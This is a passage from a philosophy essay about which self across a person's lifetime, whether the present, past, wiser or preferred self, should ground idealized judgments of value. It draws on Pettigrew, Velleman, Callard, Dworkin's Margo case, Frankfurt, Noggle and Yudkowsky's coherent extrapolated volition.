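Pettigrew replies directly to the claim that past values are irrelevant. If it were true, every past self would have a weight of zero in every decision, so to refute it he needs only one decision in which someone may reasonably give a past self some weight. He declines to use a case that Brandt attributes to Parfit and James Griffin, in which a lifelong atheist is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people think the man shouldn't call for one, which suggests that his earlier values still matter. But Pettigrew suspects that the man still holds his atheist values and that terror is tempting him to act against them. Pettigrew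 compares him with a woman who has a sincere conversion in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in a car crash on the way home. We don't mind her calling a priest, although her past values were the same as the atheist's.

Pettigrew argues instead from the sacrifices that earlier selves made. He compares them to those of Roshni's late grandmother, who worked long hours to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and gave up painting and walking to teach Roshni poetry and mathematics. Roshni is now leaning slightly against going to university, but her grandmother wanted her to go, and it seems reasonable for Roshni to let that tip the balance. Pettigrew thinks Blandine stands in the same relation to her younger selves, who stayed in to study and practise while their friends went out. He goes further and argues that a person who has justly benefited from such sacrifices has an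 obligation to give some weight to what the earlier selves wanted. The obligation is stronger if those selves gave up more, and if the person could have refused the benefit.

But Pettigrew also has to stop people from creating obligations by doing unwanted favours, so he says that an act is a sacrifice only if the person doing it was not aiming at repayment. If Roshni's grandmother taught her so that she would go to university, that was an investment, and Roshni owes her nothing on this view. The condition has an odd effect within one life. Suppose that Ana spent her evenings at 25 learning Portuguese so that she could work in Lisbon. She was investing in a plan of her own, so the wish she worked hardest for creates no debt. It would create one if she had studied only to give her older self more options. Pettigrew has to suppose that Blandine's younger selves were generous in this way. That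 is possible, but most teenagers who practise the guitar every night are investing in a plan of their own, because they want to be in a band.

The argument from sacrifice also gives past values a different role from the one they have under temporal neutrality. A debt to one's younger self is a moral reason, much like a debt to a grandmother, and owing her grandmother something doesn't make her grandmother's wishes part of what is good for Roshni. A defender of the present-self view can accept this by saying that Ana would want to repay what she owes if she thought about it.

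### More weight for the present self

Pettigrew does not think that reason requires equal weights. His main objection is alienation. He shares few memories, beliefs or traits with the man he will be in fifty years, so if he had to give that man's values as much weight as his own, the resulting instructions would feel like somebody else's. He also worries that equal weights would give people a reason to acquire whatever values are easiest to satisfy, though this worry concerns choices that change who the later selves are.

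He suggests replacing equality with psychological connectedness, an idea he takes from Parfit. Two selves are closely connected if they share many memories, beliefs and intentions, or if they value similar things. Connectedness usually fades with time, so a person may reasonably care less about her distant selves, as she cares less about a stranger than about a close friend. She cares less because the connection is weaker, not because of the date, so the view is meant to be compatible with what Plato and Sidgwick said.

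Agreement in values also matters because of cases like Fernando's. He can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. He wants to sign, but he knows that by then he will want the money for other things. Pettigrew thinks that he should sign. If the retired Fernando lost weight only because he is distant in time, he could still outweigh the present Fernando by being sufficiently greedy. On Pettigrew's proposal, a self loses weight as its relevant values move away from the present self's, so a self with more extreme demands has less influence.

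This proposal gives the right answer for Fernando, but it takes away much of what the whole-life view seemed to offer. We consult the other slices because they may disagree with the present one, and the proposal gives them less weight the more they disagree. For Ana, the only slice that wants to go abroad is also the one that differs most from the present. We saw that discounting that slice by 15 per cent is enough to keep her at home, which the present-self view also recommends.

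Weights that favour the present self also change as the person gets older. Suppose that Ana doubles the weight of whichever age she is when she considers the post. At 25, her totals are 25 for going and 17 for staying, and at 45 they are 20 and 22. She might pay a deposit at 25 to secure a future post, then pay a penalty at 45 to get out of it. With equal weights, her totals would have been 16 and 15 at both ages, and she would not have lost money by changing her mind.

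Arif Ahmed has pressed a general form of this objection against Parfit. Connectedness falls quickly at first and slowly later. A man forgets within minutes that he scratched his nose, but may remember for years a friend's message about when her baby is due. Delaying a treat by an hour therefore makes a large difference to how connected he is to the self who receives it if the treat is due today, but hardly any difference if it is due in a year. Someone who discounts future benefits by connectedness can prefer one arrangement on Monday and another on Thursday without learning anything new, and a trader could charge him for each switch.

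Pettigrew accepts that such people can be exploited but denies that this makes them irrational. Someone might prefer a ticket for *Hamilton* in the morning but one for *In the Heights* by the afternoon. She might then pay twice and end up with a ticket that she could have had for free that morning. But she may never be offered both deals, and if she had preferred *In the Heights* all day, she would have done worse in other situations by the preferences she actually had that morning. No fixed set of preferences would serve her better in every choice, judged by both her morning and her afternoon preferences.

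This seems right as a defence of Ana's rationality, but it is less help to someone who hoped the whole-life view would give her one stable answer. If the weights change, the whole-life view is unstable in the same way as the present-self view, though less so.

### Whether a life is the sum of its moments

Velleman argues that the value of a life is not the sum of how well the person is doing at each moment. He compares a life that starts with deprivation and struggle and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that contains the same good and bad moments in reverse. The totals are equal, but most people think the first life is better. Velleman claims only that this judgment is reasonable, and that it would be ruled out from the start if the value of a life were a sum.

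He also doesn't think we could fix the sum by giving later years more weight, because the value of a life depends on how its events are related. A politician who wins office after years of struggle has the reward he worked for. If he won the lottery and retired instead, he might be just as happy every day afterwards, but his struggles would have been for nothing. Similarly, a marriage may become happy after ten difficult years, or it may end in divorce and be followed by a happy second marriage. Someone could be equally well off at each moment in both cases and still reasonably think that the first made a better life.

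The whole-life view can accommodate most of this. The scores we added measure how much each slice values an option, and a slice can value an option for how it fits into a life story. Ana at 45 might give the post an extra point because it would finally put her evenings of learning Portuguese to use. Velleman's examples refute a view that adds up Ana's pleasant days, but the whole-life view need not do that.

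His explanation of why the values of moments can't simply be added poses a more serious problem. A judgment of how well off someone is at a moment is made from the perspective of that moment, and it leaves out how the moment interacts with others. He compares adding such judgments to measuring how unusual a man is by adding his physical oddity to his psychological oddity. If red hair and a hot temper tend to go together, a man with both is not doubly unusual. One could say the same of Ana's scores. Her 9 at 25 reflects how the post compared with the other things she cared about then, and her 7 at 45 reflects how staying compares with a different set of concerns. Adding the scores assumes that each means the same thing outside its original setting.

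Velleman thinks that people also have a second perspective, from which they see their lives as a whole, and that neither it nor the perspective of the moment overrides the other. This suggests a version of the whole-life view that involves no adding and would instead idealize how Ana sees her whole life. But Ana always sees her whole life from a particular age. She may see it at 25 as a story about getting away from the family home, and at 45 as one in which her travels eventually led her to where she belonged. We would still have to decide which of these views to idealize.

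Velleman would also reject the idea that Ana could benefit her younger self by going abroad now. Pettigrew can accept it, because he believes that we benefit even the dead when we bring about what they consistently valued. For Velleman, how well Ana was doing at 25 is a fact about that time, and nothing she does at 45 can change it. If fulfilling an old ambition is good for her, that is because a life is better when its efforts are rewarded than when they are wasted. On this account, Parfit has little reason to write poems unless he had struggled to become a poet, and even then it is doubtful that writing them without joy would make the struggle worthwhile.

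### Who sets the weights

To weight the slices of a life, we first have to decide what counts as a slice. We have used three of Ana's ages because the table had three rows. If her scores moved in a straight line between those ages and we counted every year from 25 to 70, the post would average about 4.8 and staying about 5.6. This would reverse the equal-weights result, because the years after 45, when she prefers to stay, outnumber the years before it. Counting every year seems less arbitrary than picking three ages, but it gives very little influence to a passion that lasted eighteen months, however much it meant to her.

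Infancy and dementia make this harder. An infant has no opinion about posts abroad. To inform her about them, we would first have to give her language and some idea of a career, and little of the infant would then remain. Velleman argues that a cow cannot care about its life as a whole because it cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so its good moments don't add up to anything for the cow. If he is right, the same seems to hold for a newborn, and we might leave her out.

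Suppose, though, that Ana develops dementia at 80 and is happy only when her brother visits. She can't consider her life as a whole any more than the baby can, but she does want something badly. The post leads by only one point, so one more slice that prefers staying by two points would reverse the result. Ana at 45 may feel that her 80-year-old self, who would not understand the question, should have no say over her career.

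Setting the weights brings back the selection regress, because it requires a standard, such as equality, length of time, or the ability to think about a whole life, and people accept different standards at different ages. Ana at 25 might have been willing to ignore everyone over 60. If we let her set the weights, we have already favoured her, and the same is true of Ana at 45. Equal weights favour nobody, but they still require a list of slices and a common scale, and Ana might not agree to them at any age.

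Pettigrew replies that the present self sets the weights because she is the only one who can, but that she may not do whatever she likes. He imagines a kidnapper who holds a group of people and lets only one of them make decisions at a time, with the role passing from one to the next. Whoever is in charge ought to consider what the others want, simply because they have no power at that moment. A person's selves are in much the same position. In his post for Open for Debate, he says that he must give his future selves some weight, since his decision affects them, and may give his present values "a bit more weight". He also allows that we might give no weight to a self with impermissible values, such as one who has come to approve of oppression.

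Beyond this, he doesn't try to stop the regress by finding the correct weights. He thinks that reason places very few limits on them, and that the limits he does defend are closer to moral ones. The rest of what he says about sacrifice, memory and shared values is for the present self to consider, and she may reasonably reach a different conclusion from someone else with the same history.

Burri finds this disappointing as practical guidance. Under the theory, reason requires only that Fernando's weights sum to one, and he can meet that requirement whether he signs the agreement or refuses. She also doubts the advice to favour nearby values, and gives the example of Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. Fernanda would like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will want to give it to charity. If Fernando should sign, then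 by the same reasoning Fernanda should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to the retired Fernanda, whose values are morally better. The theory can accommodate this by adding moral quality to the list of considerations, but nearly any judgment could be accommodated that way. Burri still recommends the book, because she believes that "no work in decision theory can ultimately do much better".

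Letting Ana at 45 set the weights may be acceptable in a theory of choice, since someone has to choose and the present self is there to do it. It is less satisfactory in an account of what makes things valuable relative to Ana, because her values at 25 and 70 then count for as much as she at 45 decides, within whatever limits morality sets. That is hard to distinguish from a present-self view held by a considerate person. Someone who wants the other slices to count in their own right needs a standard for the weights that doesn't come from Ana at 45. Burri's remark about Fernanda suggests one possibility, that some selves are better judges than others.

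## The view that it starts from a wiser or more competent moment

If some of a person's selves are better judges than others, as the case of Fernanda suggests, we could let the best judge decide instead of weighting the selves. On the competent-moment view, what is valuable relative to Ana at 45 is f(s_c, p), where s_c is the time-slice best placed to judge.

"Best placed" has to mean more than best informed, because p already gives every slice the relevant facts. The view depends on a difference between slices that p can't remove without turning a slice into somebody else. Perhaps a person can't appreciate some things without living through them, which would favour later selves. But dementia takes away abilities that we couldn't restore in imagination without replacing the patient with someone else, which would favour earlier selves.

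### Experience and the later self

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. Mill was comparing different people, but the test also seems to apply to the stages of one life. If a woman lived for parties at 20 and for her garden at 60, only her older self has experienced both.

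Age alone doesn't make Ana a competent judge, though. If she stays near her family at 45, then at 70 she still won't know what the post was like. We could suppose that she worked in Lisbon for two years in her late twenties, so that she has tried both kinds of life by 45. But Mill also thought that people can lose the capacity for a pleasure. He noticed that many people who are enthusiastic about noble things when young later sink into lower pleasures, and he believed that they had already become incapable of the higher ones and so weren't choosing as competent judges. At 70, Ana may remember Lisbon well but have lost the appetite for being a stranger that made it exciting. She had that appetite at 25 but hadn't yet been to Lisbon, so it is possible that no moment of her life passes Mill's test.

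When competent judges disagree, Mill accepts the majority's view. This is reasonable with thousands of judges, but within one life the majority depends on how many slices we count, as it did when we counted votes from Ana at three ages.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, gives later selves authority for a different reason. She examines aspiration, the work a person does to acquire a value she doesn't yet have. It is hard to see how this work could be rational, because it isn't the best way to satisfy the aspirant's current preferences.

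Leiter Reports (2018), a philosophy blog, quotes Callard's explanation, which uses the example of a student who takes a class in classical music but doesn't yet love the music. Love of the music therefore can't be her reason for taking the class. If asked why she is there, she can say the music is worth appreciating, but her words will sound a little hollow and she won't be able to add much. She also has motives she finds more embarrassing: she admires people in the class, thinks others will like her more, and fantasizes about an enriched life that includes classical music.

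Callard treats all of this as one reason with two faces. The proximate face is the part the student can grasp now, such as the admired classmates and the fantasy. The distal face is the part that only the person she is trying to become will be able to grasp fully. Callard calls such a reason "proleptic" because it anticipates a value the student is still acquiring. The student understands her reason better as she learns to hear more in the music.

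Callard needs the distal face to answer a dilemma she adapts from Galen Strawson. If the student's new value follows from values she already holds, she is only working out their implications. Someone who joins a gym for her health, hoping to come to like exercise, is in this position because she already sees the point of liking it. But if the new value doesn't follow from her old ones, she doesn't seem to have brought it about herself. Callard thinks the dilemma arises because we assume that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. She reverses this, so that the student's efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become, even though that person doesn't exist yet. This doesn't require backward causation, because the student's own desires can still cause the change.

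This explains how a later self could have authority without being alien. The young drummer may not care that he will prefer quiet evenings at 60, but the student already admires the music lover and is trying to see things as she does.

However, the explanation only works for people who aspire. Callard contrasts values that people work to acquire with things they merely end up with, such as an ulcer or an inheritance. At 25, Ana wasn't trying to become someone who would rather stay at home. And if at 45 she isn't trying to become more like her 70-year-old self, Callard's account gives that older self no authority over whether she takes the post.

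Aspiration can also go wrong. A recruit to a sect may struggle to see what the other members see, and admire the believer he hopes to become. Once he becomes that believer, he will approve of the steps that got him there. This is self-ratification, a self's endorsement of the procedure or starting point that produced it. The music lover's approval of her class is also self-ratification. If her approval showed that she is wiser than the student, the believer's approval would show that he is wiser than the recruit. Callard describes aspiration as a way of learning values, which suggests that there is something to get right. Someone who believes in objective value could say that the music is worth loving and the sect is not, but a subjectivist would need another way to tell the two cases apart.

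### Margo's instruction

Franklin-Hall suggests in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024) that a person should try to adopt her future values now if she expects to judge values better later, and disregard them if she expects to judge worse. Dementia is the obvious reason to expect worse judgment, and philosophers have argued about the authority of earlier selves mainly in that context.

The most famous example is Margo, a real patient whom the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo had Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book jumped around, and a medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier, while she was competent, she had signed an instruction refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's.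 Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin thinks that the earlier Margo should prevail. One of his arguments, which he had set out in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin 1986), is about autonomy. He proposes that we respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives by their own values and sense of character, rather than because they usually know their own interests best. The second reason doesn't explain why we let people smoke when they themselves think that they shouldn't. It would also be a poor reason to follow Margo's instruction, since people are not the best judges of circumstances they have never been in. Someone with serious dementia has lost the capacity to shape her life in this way, but Margo had it when she wrote her instruction, and deciding how her life should end was part of shaping the whole.

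Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, Dworkin thinks we should give him the blood, even if we are sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has deranged him, and he would recover his mind if he lived, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. He would be appalled afterwards in both cases, so the difference is whether he was competent to change his mind. By the same reasoning, Margo hasn't changed hers. Dworkin admits that this has an austere consequence: a demented patient's right to autonomy would require us to refuse him treatment even if he pleaded for it. He allows that we might be unable to do this, or have other good reasons not to.

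Dworkin's second argument is that following the instruction would be best for Margo. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values become a reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives an example of each. Giving a grown woman dolls because she once enjoyed them is pointless, but if a sailor cared about his beautiful wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he is dead. Dworkin holds that Margo can no longer form new critical interests, and that her old ones are still hers and matter more than her experiential interests. If so, letting her die is good for her as well as respectful.

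One can accept the distinction and still doubt this. In the encyclopedia entry, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that a period of senility at the end of an otherwise successful life can do only limited damage to the story of that life, while survival is vital to the patient now. Franklin-Hall thinks it implausible that the smallest gain in someone's critical interests matters more than avoiding intense and prolonged pain.

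Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, rejects the argument at an earlier step by denying that past desires bear on a person's present good at all. Her example is Rupina, who signed a directive like Margo's. She knew that some patients with dementia are content, but disliked the thought of her life ending in a demented phase. Rupina now has dementia, is happy most of the time and is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for her. She accepts that there may be a moral reason to honour a desire because a competent adult formed it, and leaves open whether we should honour Rupina's. But competent adults sometimes think carefully about what they want, get it, and find that they are worse off by their own standards.

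This last point is weaker against an idealizing account, because the idealization is supposed to remove the ignorance that leads careful people to disappointment. We can start from the earlier Rupina and give her full information about the life she would have with dementia. If she still prefers to die, the disagreement is about whether a value Rupina no longer holds can determine what is good for her today.

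### The patient who is there now

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, sides with the patient as she is now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dresser argues that a decision made now can affect only the present and the future, so there is no point in serving interests the patient no longer has. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser 1995) argues that directives to hasten death should sometimes be disregarded if patients can still enjoy and participate in their lives. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser 2018) adds that people often overestimate how much illness or injury will reduce their well-being, and that patients often adapt to a life very different from the one they used to value.

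Bad forecasts give doctors reason to be careful with directives, but they don't show that idealization should start from the present patient. If Margo signed only because she expected to be miserable, full information might have changed her mind, and we could follow what she would have written instead. This reply doesn't help with Rupina's case, because she knew she might be content. Dresser's claim that past interests can no longer be served applies to both women, and Dworkin answers it with the example of the sailor's boat. Whether that answer succeeds probably depends on whether one thinks the sailor himself gains anything when someone looks after his boat.

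Dresser has also argued that severe dementia may leave a different person in the patient's body. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and concedes that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it didn't. The earlier Margo would then be someone else, so the choice would no longer be between moments of one life.

Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts more of Dworkin's framework than Dresser does but disputes his claim that patients like Margo can't form critical interests. She points out that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having genuine values and being able to act on them. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the ability to act on values while sparing the ability to have them. A patient may still believe that helping others is good, or be devoted to her family, even though her short-term memory is too poor for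 her to do much about either. Jaworska thinks having values matters more, because a carer can help the patient act on them. In her view, a patient who can still value things keeps her standing as someone capable of autonomy, and her present values determine what is best for her, even if she once valued independence above everything and asked not to be kept alive without it.

On Jaworska's account, a person who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop valuing it and can give some reason why. In later work she lowers the requirement to caring, which requires a sustained pattern of emotional concern but no judgment about what is good. Suppose again that Ana has dementia at 80 and is happy only when her brother visits. Dworkin would go by what Ana wanted before the disease, while Jaworska would go by what Ana wants now, provided that Ana cares about her brother and isn't just pleased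 at the moment he walks in.

Franklin-Hall objects that both positions are all or nothing. Dworkin and Jaworska judge what is good for a patient by her present outlook until she falls below some threshold, and by her past outlook after that. Ms. Bell always wanted to keep her heirlooms in the family, but now that she has dementia she happily gives them to neighbours. Suppose that at 85 she no longer cares about the heirlooms but still cares about other things, and that by 88 she cares about nothing. On Jaworska's later view, keeping the heirlooms in the family is not in Ms. Bell's interests at 85 but is again at 88. It seems odd that it could become in her interests again because she stopped caring about everything else.

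Franklin-Hall would instead ask about each value separately. A person's current values normally have authority because she has revised her earlier ones and is answerable for the change. She is answerable in that she can still understand what she used to care about, and it makes sense to ask why she stopped. If dementia has destroyed that understanding, she hasn't revised the old value, and it still counts towards her good. He quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". But the simpler things she has come to enjoy count too, so Ms. Bell could have an interest in keeping the heirlooms in the family and another in the pleasure of giving.

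Sometimes the earlier self is the one who favors treatment. In an example that Franklin-Hall takes from Jaworska, Mr. O'Connor was a devout man who thought it unacceptable to withhold lifesaving measures for any reason. Alzheimer's eroded his beliefs, and he now grieves for his wife and says he is ready to die. Even if he can no longer understand his old convictions, they still carry some weight.

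When old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall imagines the person as she was just before the impairment. This earlier self observes her present self, sympathises with that self's priorities, and says what she would want if she were about to take her place. The idealization therefore starts from the last competent slice. Franklin-Hall admits that this may seem to favour the past, but he sees no alternative, because only the unimpaired person can consider both perspectives. This defence is fair, but it leaves Ms. Bell at 85 supplying evidence for a decision that her younger self makes. If her younger self is unmoved by how much she enjoys giving things away, that enjoyment may count for little.

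Franklin-Hall's account also gives no support to Ana at 25 against Ana at 45. He considers the idea that we should follow a person's later values because she has had more time to learn, and points out that this would sometimes mean overruling a competent adult in favour of her more reasonable younger self. He thinks this would ignore what it means to make up one's mind, which people do over time, with later judgments replacing earlier ones. Ana at 45 can understand why she once wanted to go abroad, so she is answerable for no longer wanting it, even if she never made a deliberate decision.

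### Acting on an earlier self's wishes

In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, relying on a written request the woman had made before she lost the ability to decide. The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee, and relatives held the woman when she moved during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor, and in April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands let the acquittal stand. It held that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient whose dementia prevents her from expressing her will, if the other legal conditions are met.

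One of those conditions is that the patient is suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. So the earlier self can make the request, but a doctor may carry it out only if the present patient's condition is bad enough. Margo, who was happy, would not have qualified. The court also accepted that a patient's later behaviour could count against following her request. The court's position is more cautious than Dworkin's, though the cases are not quite parallel, since withholding antibiotics is a smaller thing to ask of a doctor than giving a lethal injection.

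Most people leave no clear instructions. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, to predict which treatment she would choose if she could. The prediction is meant to help relatives and doctors, who already have to guess.

Such a model also needs a starting point. Suppose Ana wrote long, confiding emails in her twenties but in her sixties sent mostly short messages about lifts and dentists. A model trained on everything would have far more evidence about the young Ana. Its developers could give more weight to recent writing, but what she wrote in the year before her diagnosis might already reflect the disease. They would have to decide when she was last herself, which they couldn't learn from her emails.

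Dworkin would not treat such a prediction as a decision by the patient. In one case he mentions, relatives persuaded a judge to end a man's care by arguing that he had been vigorous and had loved physical activity he could no longer do. Dworkin thinks this may be evidence about what is good for the man, but it gives nobody a duty to obey. Autonomy is supposed to let people construct their own lives, and it doesn't entitle others to finish a life in the way that seems most in character. An idealizing subjectivist has more use for predictions, since f(s, p) is a claim about what someone would want. But we have to choose s before we can judge whether a prediction is accurate.

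### Who decides which moment is wiser

At 25, Ana might say that a wise person takes risks while she can, and that old people mistake tiredness for contentment. At 70, she might say that wisdom means knowing which attachments last. Each would then choose herself as the judge. Ana at 45 is poorly placed to decide between them, because she already agrees with the 70-year-old about the post, and people tend to disparage their past selves. The selection regress therefore returns, because Ana's younger and older selves disagree about what wisdom is.

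The regress is less of a problem when the slices agree, as Ana's probably would about not consulting her while she is drunk or delirious. In the dementia case, the earlier Margo has a view about whether the demented Margo should decide, and the later Margo has no opposing view only because she can't follow the question. Dresser could reasonably object that this lack of opposition doesn't amount to consent from the person whose life is at stake.

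A purely cognitive test of competence might avoid the regress. We could ask whether a person understands the relevant information, can reason about it and can communicate a choice, without asking whether she chooses well. People who disagree about nearly everything else could accept such a test. It is also fairly easy to apply, though the result depends on which decision the person faces. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone may be unable to make a very complex medical decision but still able to make simpler everyday ones.

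Most philosophers who discuss dementia require more than this. Dworkin requires a general capacity to live by a coherent set of values, and he suggests that choices "radically discontinuous" with a person's earlier values may show that she has lost it. This test favors the earlier self, and a healthy 45-year-old who had just converted to a strict religion might fail it. Franklin-Hall requires emotional appreciation as well as understanding. One of his examples is Mr. Amato, who used to care a great deal about privacy and now walks around his care home half undressed. He may still know what privacy is but be unable to feel any of his former concern for it. He does seem to be missing something. But if a test covers what a person is able to care about, whoever applies it has to decide which losses of concern are impairments and which are ordinary changes of heart.

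We don't have to make that decision if the test leaves out emotion, but Ana passes such a test at both 25 and 70. We could rank the two ages by how well she does, but the ranking would depend on which abilities we thought mattered most for choosing a way of life. Speed of reasoning tends to peak in early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge keep growing for decades. Ana might weigh these abilities differently at different ages.

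Even if Ana reasoned better at 25 by every measure, it is hard to see why that should give her liking for foreign cities more authority than what she cares about at 70. The procedure has already corrected errors in reasoning at both ages, so Ana at 25 and Ana at 70 differ only in what they care about. Ana may still have a view about which of these women she would rather be.

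## The view that it starts from the self one would prefer to be

The day after the row with her brother, Ana may say that she wasn't herself on Thursday, meaning that her resentment that day is no guide to what she wants. On the preferred-self view, idealization starts from the self she would, on reflection, choose to be or to be judged by, and it leaves out the moods and desires she disowns.

This view is appealing after the difficulties with calm conditions and wise moments, because Ana, rather than someone else, decides whether fear distorts judgment or whether people grow wiser with age. It also seems the most respectful way to treat her.

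Ana may prefer to be one self but to be judged by another. At 45, she might love to be 25 again but prefer to leave a decision about her savings to herself at 70. She might also want to be judged by a self who never exists, such as a braver Ana. The choice of starting point depends on whose judgment she would accept, though people often approach it by asking who they would like to be.

### Disowning a desire

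Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguishes ordinary desires from second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't has one of each. A person has a second-order volition when he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. By siding with his desire to abstain, the unwilling addict makes it more truly his own, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will.

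Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, draws the stronger conclusion that a desire gives a person no reason to act if he rejects it. He imagines that a man who dearly loves his son suddenly has a desire to kill him, and rejects it. Frankfurt thinks the man has no reason at all to shoot his son, and that it would be preposterous to say he has a weak reason that his other reasons outweigh. On this account, merely having a desire gives a person the problem of whether to accept or disown it. He gives it some place among his priorities, however low, if he accepts it, and none if he disowns it, even if it is strong enough to overpower him.

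Averaging Ana's moods over a month would only reduce the weight of Thursday's resentment, but this view gives it no weight if she disowns it. That would be true even if the resentment had lasted a year.

Frankfurt was writing about freedom and reasons for action, but his distinction also bears on value. Holton mentions in the lecture notes *Free Will XII* that the philosopher David Lewis identified what a person values with what she desires to desire. On that proposal, Ana could want something on Thursday without valuing it.

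The difficulty with this view is that a person may disown different desires at different times. Frankfurt holds that what counts is a person's current effort to define and manage herself, whatever the history of her desires. But Ana, who disowns her resentment on Friday, may have disowned her affection for her brother on Thursday as a weakness that he exploits. Each effort was current when she made it, so Frankfurt's criterion doesn't settle which day to start from.

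People can also disown the wrong things on a good day. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, discusses an objection that David Velleman based on one of Freud's patients, known as the Rat Man. The patient both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks this made him ill, and that Frankfurt advises people with conflicting desires to do much the same. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, whereas someone can disown a desire while fully aware of it.

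This reply seems right, but Peeters has a further worry. He describes a student who envies a rival's higher grade but also wants to congratulate him. The student sides with the wish to congratulate, perhaps because he wants to seem generous to others and to himself. The self he prefers would then be partly a public image. Full information might solve this problem if he would give up the image once he saw why he had adopted it, but some people would see why clearly and still keep it.

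### The core of a person

Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, gives a different account of what makes some desires more a person's own than others. He pictures her beliefs and desires as a web. The centre holds the convictions, values and projects around which she has built the rest, such as a religious faith or raising a family, and the edge holds whims and passing moods. A change preserves her integrity, in Noggle's sense, if it leaves the central concerns in place, so that she can still identify with the person she becomes.

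Noggle thinks second-order desires usually get their content from the core, which would explain why they seem to have special authority. When the two conflict, he gives priority to the core. Suppose Ana wishes she were less attached to her family because a friend has mocked her for it. Her wish is a second-order desire, but she has arranged much of her life around the attachment, so on Noggle's account the attachment is a better guide to who she is. This improves on Frankfurt's version, because a preference about oneself can be shallow.

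Noggle's theory allows only moderate idealization. We may correct beliefs and desires at the edge of the web. For example, Cathy's only reason for not wanting a cat is her false belief that she is allergic to them, so having one could still be good for her. But we should leave the centre largely intact. An observer who considered Noggle's options from every outlook Noggle could acquire would have to include his outlooks as a Jesuit monk and as a neo-Nazi, and Noggle can't identify with what he would want as either. There may also be no definite answer to what a person would want after such a radical change, because it is unclear how much of her would remain.

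A preferred self can therefore be too remote to determine what is good for someone. In Noggle's comparison, knowing a good move in draughts does not help a chess player, though before she starts she can sensibly ask which game to play. What would make Ana's life go well for her is a question within the game she is playing. Whether she should become a nun may be a question about which game to play, and Noggle thinks we typically answer such questions by appealing to moral ideals or to ideals of an admirable life. He accepts that there is no sharp line between the web's centre and its edge, and so none between the two kinds of question.

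Integrity narrows the choice of a starting point but doesn't settle it, because a person's core can change too. If a love of distant places was central to Ana at 25 and her family is central to her now, each Ana could reject the other as someone she can't identify with. Alternatively, her central concern may always have been to be useful to people, and the post and her family may have appealed to her as ways to do that. The conflict would then be near the edge of the web, and information about where she would be more useful might resolve it.

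### Two clauses in coherent extrapolated volition

Two clauses in Yudkowsky's definition of CEV give people some say over which version of themselves counts. One refers to what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky illustrates this with Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition, meaning what he would want after extrapolation, does not include killing Steve.

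The other clause is "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Fred's volition should take into account only the desires and parts of his personality that he would want it to. So we first ask whether Fred wants a given desire included, and then ask what he wants done. Yudkowsky describes this as requiring the procedure to be consistent under reflection.

Fred is an easy case because nearly everything about him condemns the killing, including his moral beliefs, his hopes for himself and the judgment of the man he would become. Suppose instead that his hope of being free of hatred would fade, and that at 60 he would be proud of having killed Steve and think his earlier wish to be a better man was sentimental. The phrase "the people we wished we were" doesn't specify whether we should use Fred's wish today or his wish at 60.

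*CEV*, a forum post, objects that this clause brings in the opinions on which people differ most. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat other people much the same from day to day, but each would find the others' ideal worlds hellish. The post predicts that these remote ideals would dominate people's wishes about who to be. It compares different people, but something similar could happen within one life. Ana may be about as kind to waiters at 45 as she was at 25, although the woman she hopes to become has changed completely. If so, starting from the selves she preferred at each age could lead to more disagreement than starting from her actual selves.

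### Who does the preferring

Both clauses depend on what a person wishes, and she can have different wishes before and after idealization. One writer who had long leaned towards idealizing subjectivism has argued that using either set of wishes creates problems.

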